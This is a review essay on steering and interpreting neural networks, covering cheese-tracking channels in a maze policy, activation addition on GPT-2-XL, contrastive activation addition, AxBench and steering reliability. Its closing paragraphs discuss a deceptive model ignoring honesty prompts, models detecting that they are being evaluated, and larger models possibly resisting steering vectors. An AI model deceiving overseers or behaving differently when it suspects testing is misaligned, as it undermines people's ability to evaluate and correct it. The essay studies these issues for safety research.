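*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a September 2024 course project on the same network, began with the hypothesis that cheese affects the mouse only when the mouse is near it. In its vector fields for 15×15 mazes without interior walls, adding cheese changed the arrows around it but had little effect farther away. The researcher then trained probes, which are simple models trained to predict a fact from a layer's activations. The researcher expected probes on later layers to fail to detect the cheese when the mouse was too far away to respond to it.

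The probes detected the cheese perfectly in most layers, and with 90% accuracy even at the policy head. Distance affected how strongly some layers responded to the cheese. With the cheese fixed in the bottom-left corner, the researcher moved the mouse away along the diagonal and measured how much the cheese changed each layer's activations. In the early layers, the change was about the same at every distance. From the third IMPALA block onwards, the change depended on distance, most of all in the fully connected layer, and had mostly faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

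The layer with the cheese-tracking channels comes before that point, so it responds to the cheese about equally whether or not the mouse is close enough to act on it. This favours the commenter's view that channel 55 represents a location. The researcher acknowledged that the evidence is correlational and that a maze without walls is far from anything in training.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Trim and Grayston examined a maze network from the same family. They found channels that respond to walls, paths and, in the second IMPALA block, the area around the mouse, but none that responds specifically to the cheese, and suggested that the network might have learned to ignore it. The course project's probes help to explain why they found no such channel. Detecting the cheese took more than 100 activations at the first residual addition, more than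 50 at the second, and only one at the third, where Team Shard had found channel 55. The early layers seem to spread the information over many activations, so a person looking at one channel at a time would miss it. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) used probes on an agent with a modified version of the architecture, and they also detected cheese at one chosen position almost perfectly from early layers onwards.

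Trim and Grayston also tested the idea that the mouse treats the corner as a first stop on the way to the cheese. They placed the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The mouse had about a 51% chance of moving down and less than a 10% chance of moving left, towards the cheese. This counts against the idea, although the test used only one maze.

A participant in ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, had already studied the output end of the network in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (July 2023). The participant made two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other, then looked for activations that changed between them. Channel 121 of the last convolutional layer stood out. The sum of its activations was high when the path to the cheese led up,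 and the sum for channel 73 was high when the path led right.

The participant then took 1,000 mazes with cheese in the training region and 1,000 with cheese elsewhere, all with the mouse at a decision square and a total above 30 in channel 121. In the first set, the path to the cheese led up in 99.5% of mazes, and up was the mouse's most likely move in 99.7%. In the second set, up was still the most likely move in 95% of mazes, but the cheese lay that way in only 39%. In the others, going up led to the corner. So the later layers still respond to the channel by moving the mouse up, even when the channel is no longer a good guide to the cheese. The two sets are not fully comparable, because decision squares in the first are closer to the cheese on average.

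To test whether the channel causes the movement, the participant set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse up, but it is weaker evidence about goal misgeneralization, since removing any upward push should help a mouse that starts at the bottom left and needs to reach the bottom right. The participant proposed that many such components each push for an action, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up the pushes. A commenter noted that this matches shard theory, and the participant agreed, though they had not had the theory in mind while writing.

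None of these studies traces how the network gets from the location held in channel 55 to the direction held in channel 121 through the walls of a particular maze. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), on a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, lists the Team Shard paper among work that finds representations without analysing the algorithm the network learned. This description leaves out the team's experiments in changing behaviour, but it is right that they did not analyse the algorithm. The team wrote in March 2023 that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels.

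### Other game-playing agents

In the October paper, the team claim that, to their knowledge, they were the first to interpret a policy network that was not a toy and the first to pinpoint representations of goals inside one. The first claim is hard to accept, because Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already examined a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which the agent must avoid enemies and buzzsaws. Their network had five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the maze network, but it trained for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as many. They found features in the CoinRun network's third convolutional layer that detect coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

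They also edited the network to test what they had found. They changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer received the buzzsaw feature, which was nearly the same as setting one channel to zero. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible without editing the network, the agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, just as real cheese had a stronger effect than Team Shard's edits.

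The second claim holds up better if read narrowly. Hilton and colleagues had found a feature that detects the coin, which is the CoinRun agent's goal, but the features they edited were for hazards, and they removed those features rather than moving them. Team Shard went further by moving the internal signal for an agent's goal to make it pursue a chosen place. The March post had made a more modest claim, describing the earlier result as conceptually similar. Turner had used the buzzsaw edit as a benchmark, and early in the project he gave a 70% chance that subtracting activation vectors would work at least as well. He lowered this to 40% on 4 March, after realizing that buzzsaws move around the screen, and raised it to 60% five days later after further results.

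Agents with several targets may not have channels like the eleven that track the cheese. In Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game, then changed only the object at the end of a corridor. Single channels in the first layer could identify the blue key, the red key or the gem, but in the later convolutional layers the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. The average activations over an episode rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

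This let the researchers change which object the agent took first by adding the same number to every activation in the last convolutional layer. In a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, the unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8, it took the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first in 52% of trials. Steering vectors like those from the maze study gave much less precise control.

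Negative activations seemed to be mostly noise in channel 55, but here they marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms sent the agent down the remaining arm every time. The results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, so the difference from the cheese channels could be due to the number of targets, the smaller architecture or the game itself.

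## Steering GPT-2-XL and later language models, May 2023 to 2026

Turner suspected early on that the cheese vector was one case of a general technique. In the March 2023 results post, he proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture, that edits this simple can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. His example was a niceness vector, made in the same way from prompts that invite nice replies and prompts that invite the opposite.

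In January, when he had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% probability that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March because several other vectors had failed in the maze network. On 9 March he raised it to 65%, after seeing further results and learning of related work. He wrote that whether the edits would work deeply or reliably was a separate question.

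Julian Schulz, who commented on drafts of the team's next post, explained how the conjecture draws on shard theory. In his account, a network's weights hold its general behaviour, while its activations hold information about the current situation. If an agent has a single goal, one would expect it to be in the weights, where editing the activations would not change it. But if the agent has several goals that different situations activate, the activations would hold information about which goal is active, and editing them could change it. Schulz expected it to be harder to steer an agent towards a goal it had never learned.

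### Adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate"

In May, Turner, MacDiarmid, Udell, Thiergart and Mini tried the idea on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of 1,600 numbers, the residual stream, and each of its 48 layers reads these lists and adds to them. The lists that come out of the last layer give the probabilities for the next token. The team's method, activation addition, works like this:

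1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and store the activations just before layer 6.
2. Do the same for "Hate". GPT-2-XL splits this word into two tokens, so the team put a space after "Love" to make the prompts equally long.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at each position, and multiply the result by 5.
4. Run the model on a new prompt, such as "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, add the result to the first positions, then let the pass continue.

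This is the same operation as with the cheese vector, but with a coefficient of 5 instead of −1. One completion began "you're a coward" without the edit, while the model wrote "you're a wonderful person" with it. The subtraction matters because adding "Love" alone produced rather unloving text, even with a coefficient of 10.

These examples are better evidence of what the method can do than of how often it works. The team generated three completions with the edit and three without, and printed the most striking pair. For the example at the top of the post, they chose from thirty because they wanted a sharp change of mood without swearing. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the paper that followed in August, used the same example on its first page but described it only as the best of three.

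### Effects on other text

The team also measured perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of n tokens, its perplexity on the text is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

so better predictions mean a lower number. They had GPT-4 summarize recent trends in the wedding industry and in the shipping industry, and ran each sentence through GPT-2-XL with and without a vector made from " weddings" minus a space. They tried adding it before each of the 48 layers. Everywhere except at the very first layer, the vector lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences. Before layer 9 it also raised perplexity on the shipping sentences, but at layers 10 to 17 it did not. A description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread gave the same pattern as the shipping text.

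The team tested whether the vector just acts as an extra word by putting "weddings" in front of each sentence as ordinary text and comparing the results. Steering multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding sentences and by 0.994 on unrelated ones. Prepending the word multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132, so it helped nearly as much on wedding sentences but raised perplexity on unrelated ones. This is good evidence that steering differs from inserting a word. It is little evidence about whether steering beats a good prompt, and the team conceded that no competent prompt writer would simply prepend "weddings".

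For the August paper, Turner and colleagues generated 200 completions of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer where they added the steering vector. Steering worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. But layer 6 is among the layers where the same vector made sentences about shipping harder to predict, so the figures for the strongest effect and the fewest side effects come from different layers. In another test, a wedding vector hardly changed how often the model correctly filled in the missing word in nearly 30,000 statements of general knowledge.

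As a control, the team added a random vector of the same size as an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. The completions looked much like unsteered ones. At ten times that size, the text changed noticeably (the model began calling Shrek "she") but stayed about as coherent. The anger vector also changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector of the same size did. Its effect on the mood of the text must therefore come from its direction, not just its size. Random vectors disrupted GPT-2-XL less than the maze network, whose policy became somewhat incoherent under a similar control.

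### What did not work

An hour's search found no vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French. Subtracting the activations for "My name is" from those for "Je m'appelle" gave a vector that produced English sentences about an animal called the "appelle". A reader then built a vector from 56 additions, using sentences that began in English and ended in French, and it made GPT-2-small, a smaller model in the same family, switch to something like French. Turner found that this also worked on GPT-2-XL at layer 20, but the French was poor and the additions supplied more than 90% of the content at the positions they changed. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) instead obtains language vectors by averaging activations over Wikipedia documents in each language, and sets the steering strength separately for each input.

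The team could not give the model conditional instructions either. They tried a vector meant to make it scream after the word "goose", but on a prompt about geese in New York's parks the model produced incoherent text with no scream. Small changes in wording also mattered. The vector "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but "anger" minus "calm" had little effect, although the two vectors were about equally large.

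Large coefficients had unpredictable effects. The anger vector left the text readable at a coefficient of 2,000, but a vector from longer sentences about weddings made it unreadable at 100. A comment under the post explains that each layer rescales the activations before using them, so once a vector dominates a position, making it larger changes almost nothing. Turner inferred that the text survives if later positions do not need the information the vector has overwritten. The two vectors may therefore have behaved differently because the anger vector covered two tokens of a fairly long prompt, while the wedding vector covered most of an eight-token one. The shorter " weddings" vector at layer 16 began to do damage above a coefficient of 3, and the team admitted that some of their showcase examples, with coefficients up to 15, had probably degraded the model.

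### What was new

Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters had already steered a language model with added vectors in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They froze GPT-2-small, started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model produce a chosen sentence. They also changed the sentiment of text by doing arithmetic on these vectors. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) had edited facts in a larger model with learned vectors. In 2016, White had computed a "smile vector" for generated faces by subtracting the average vector for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones.

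Team Shard made the narrower claim that they were the first to steer a language model this way without using optimization to find the vector. In the August paper, they credited Subramani's and Hernandez's groups with pioneering activation engineering, which the May post had named. They also noted that Li and colleagues had independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful, using labelled data to choose where to intervene.

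Some readers thought the May post still oversold its novelty. One objected to the phrase "a new way of interacting" with language models and argued that taking a simple average is more or less one step of gradient descent, so learned and subtracted vectors are variations on one idea. The two methods are conceptually similar, but subtraction is much faster in practice because it takes two short forward passes instead of a training run. The team found many of their vectors within minutes. Another reader, Thomas Kwa, called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, but later that month ranked reinforcement learning from human feedback above it. He also objected to the name "algebraic value editing", since nobody knew whether the method edited values. Turner replied that he had dropped the name for that reason.

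### The paper's later claims

In 2024 Turner and colleagues retitled the paper *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They added experiments on Meta's language models OPT and LLaMA-3, and a claim of state-of-the-art results in making text less toxic and reversing its sentiment. Their sentiment figures support only part of that claim. Asked to continue positive text negatively, OPT succeeded 17.5% of the time without help, 30.7% with a prompt and 43.2% with activation addition. PREADD, a rival method that adjusts word probabilities as the model writes, reached 63.1% on the same model. PREADD also did better on OPT at turning negative text positive, with 62.4% against 56.4%. The highest figure for activation addition, 66.9%, came from the newer LLaMA-3. Activation addition produced much more fluent text than PREADD, but less fluent text than the unsteered model.

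Other claims became more modest. The August 2023 version described the method as needing no labelled data, while the later version describes it as needing "minimal" labelled data, namely the pair of prompts. The later version also describes prompting as more flexible and needing fewer resources, and calls the space saved in the prompt a small benefit now that models can read millions of tokens. The idea that steering changes a model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities" remains speculation in the discussion section.

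### Averaging over many prompts

A vector from one pair of prompts also picks up whatever else differs between them. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), a group that included Turner and Schulz, dealt with this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging over hundreds of pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻),

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for an example that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel out. They then added v at every position after the user's prompt, where activation addition had usually changed only the first few positions.

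Rimsky and colleagues steered behaviours in Llama 2 Chat such as giving made-up answers instead of factual ones. These behaviours are closer to the original conjecture than talking about weddings is. They found that the vectors changed the behaviours even on top of finetuning and system prompt instructions, with little loss of capability. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

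### Golden Gate Claude and the question of credit

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had fixed one internal feature at a high value. Turner went back to the March 2023 post to "claim the points" he had earned. He called himself extremely prescient and argued that researchers give too little credit to both the maze study and the GPT-2-XL work.

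His forecast was a good one, though he now remembered it as a 60% chance that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. He had actually recorded a 60% chance that it could quickly change their values, which is harder to establish. The technical link to Golden Gate Claude is loose. Anthropic found its feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into many separate features, rather than by subtracting one forward pass's activations from another's. The closest counterpart in the maze study is the retargeting edit, which, like Golden Gate Claude, fixed an activation at a high value.

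The complaint about credit seems stronger for the maze paper than for the language-model paper. *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* credits activation steering to Turner and colleagues alone, and *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) lists their paper alongside papers by Subramani's and Rimsky's groups. In its review of work on steering with fixed vectors, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites the language-model paper and six others but not the maze paper. The omission is defensible because *AXBENCH* is about language models.

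### Steering against prompting and finetuning

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts, had GPT-4o mini write training examples for each, and applied the methods to two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), whether it followed the user's instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

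3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which counts as zero if any grade is zero. A model that talks about the concept and ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
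|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a light form of finetuning | 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The difference between averages is the method most like contrastive activation addition. It was among the best at detecting concepts but far behind prompting at steering, even though Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept and gave the prompts no similar tuning. A direction can thus detect a concept reliably without controlling it well. With every vector method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. On the larger model, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the score for the difference between averages stayed low.

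One limitation of AxBench is that its concepts came from automatically written labels for autoencoder features. These labels tend to focus on particular words and miss broader ideas, so AxBench is a better test of whether a model can be made to mention something than of whether it can be made honest.

Turner's later work at Google DeepMind addressed honesty more directly. He and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5 that raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by more than 10% while mostly preserving its capabilities. On an updated version of Gemini 1.5, prompting worked much better, and the vectors no longer beat it. They ended the project and called the result "largely negative", though they cautioned that TruthfulQA may not measure truthfulness well.

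*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) reports the best recent result in favour of steering. Clark trained a steering method on 800 pairs of sentences that differed in a single contrasting word. On a test of everyday moral dilemmas, the method scored 6.9 times as high as prompting, and it did better on five of the six values tested. The test used Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, and AxBench suggests that prompting is weakest on small models.

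### How reliable are the vectors?

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. When Tan and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 and Qwen chat models, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant share of inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on why this happens, reports that this was partly due to the models' bias towards certain answers, such as "A" over "B". How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model, and vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model already tended to show the behaviour. This fits Schulz's expectation about goals a model has not learned. A 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven worked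 on average, but their effects varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended.

Related methods have similar problems. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three of them on up to 36 models and found that the results varied substantially. The original studies had used a handful of models.

The main argument for continuing to work on steering is that prompting may fail where safety matters most. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that a deceptive model could ignore a request to be honest, whereas a vector acts directly on its activations. The post also notes that contrastive methods often need many examples of the bad behaviour, which a model that rarely misbehaves may not provide. Steering can also help without controlling the final answer. In *Steering Vectors Can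 Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty*, researchers used vectors to generate more honest versions of a model's answers. Comparing these with the original answers helped other models spot flattery and manipulation that they normally missed.

Researchers now also steer models' awareness that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing activations towards "this is an evaluation" made Olmo3 models voice that suspicion more often. The largest increase in the average judge score was about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for the 32-billion-parameter one, and strong steering could degrade performance overall. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the smaller effect in the larger model is consistent with the warning in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* that larger models may learn to resist simple contrastive vectors. Its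 author thinks that more elaborate methods, such as removing features found by sparse autoencoders, may keep working for longer, and that they seem to work on the leading Claude models.
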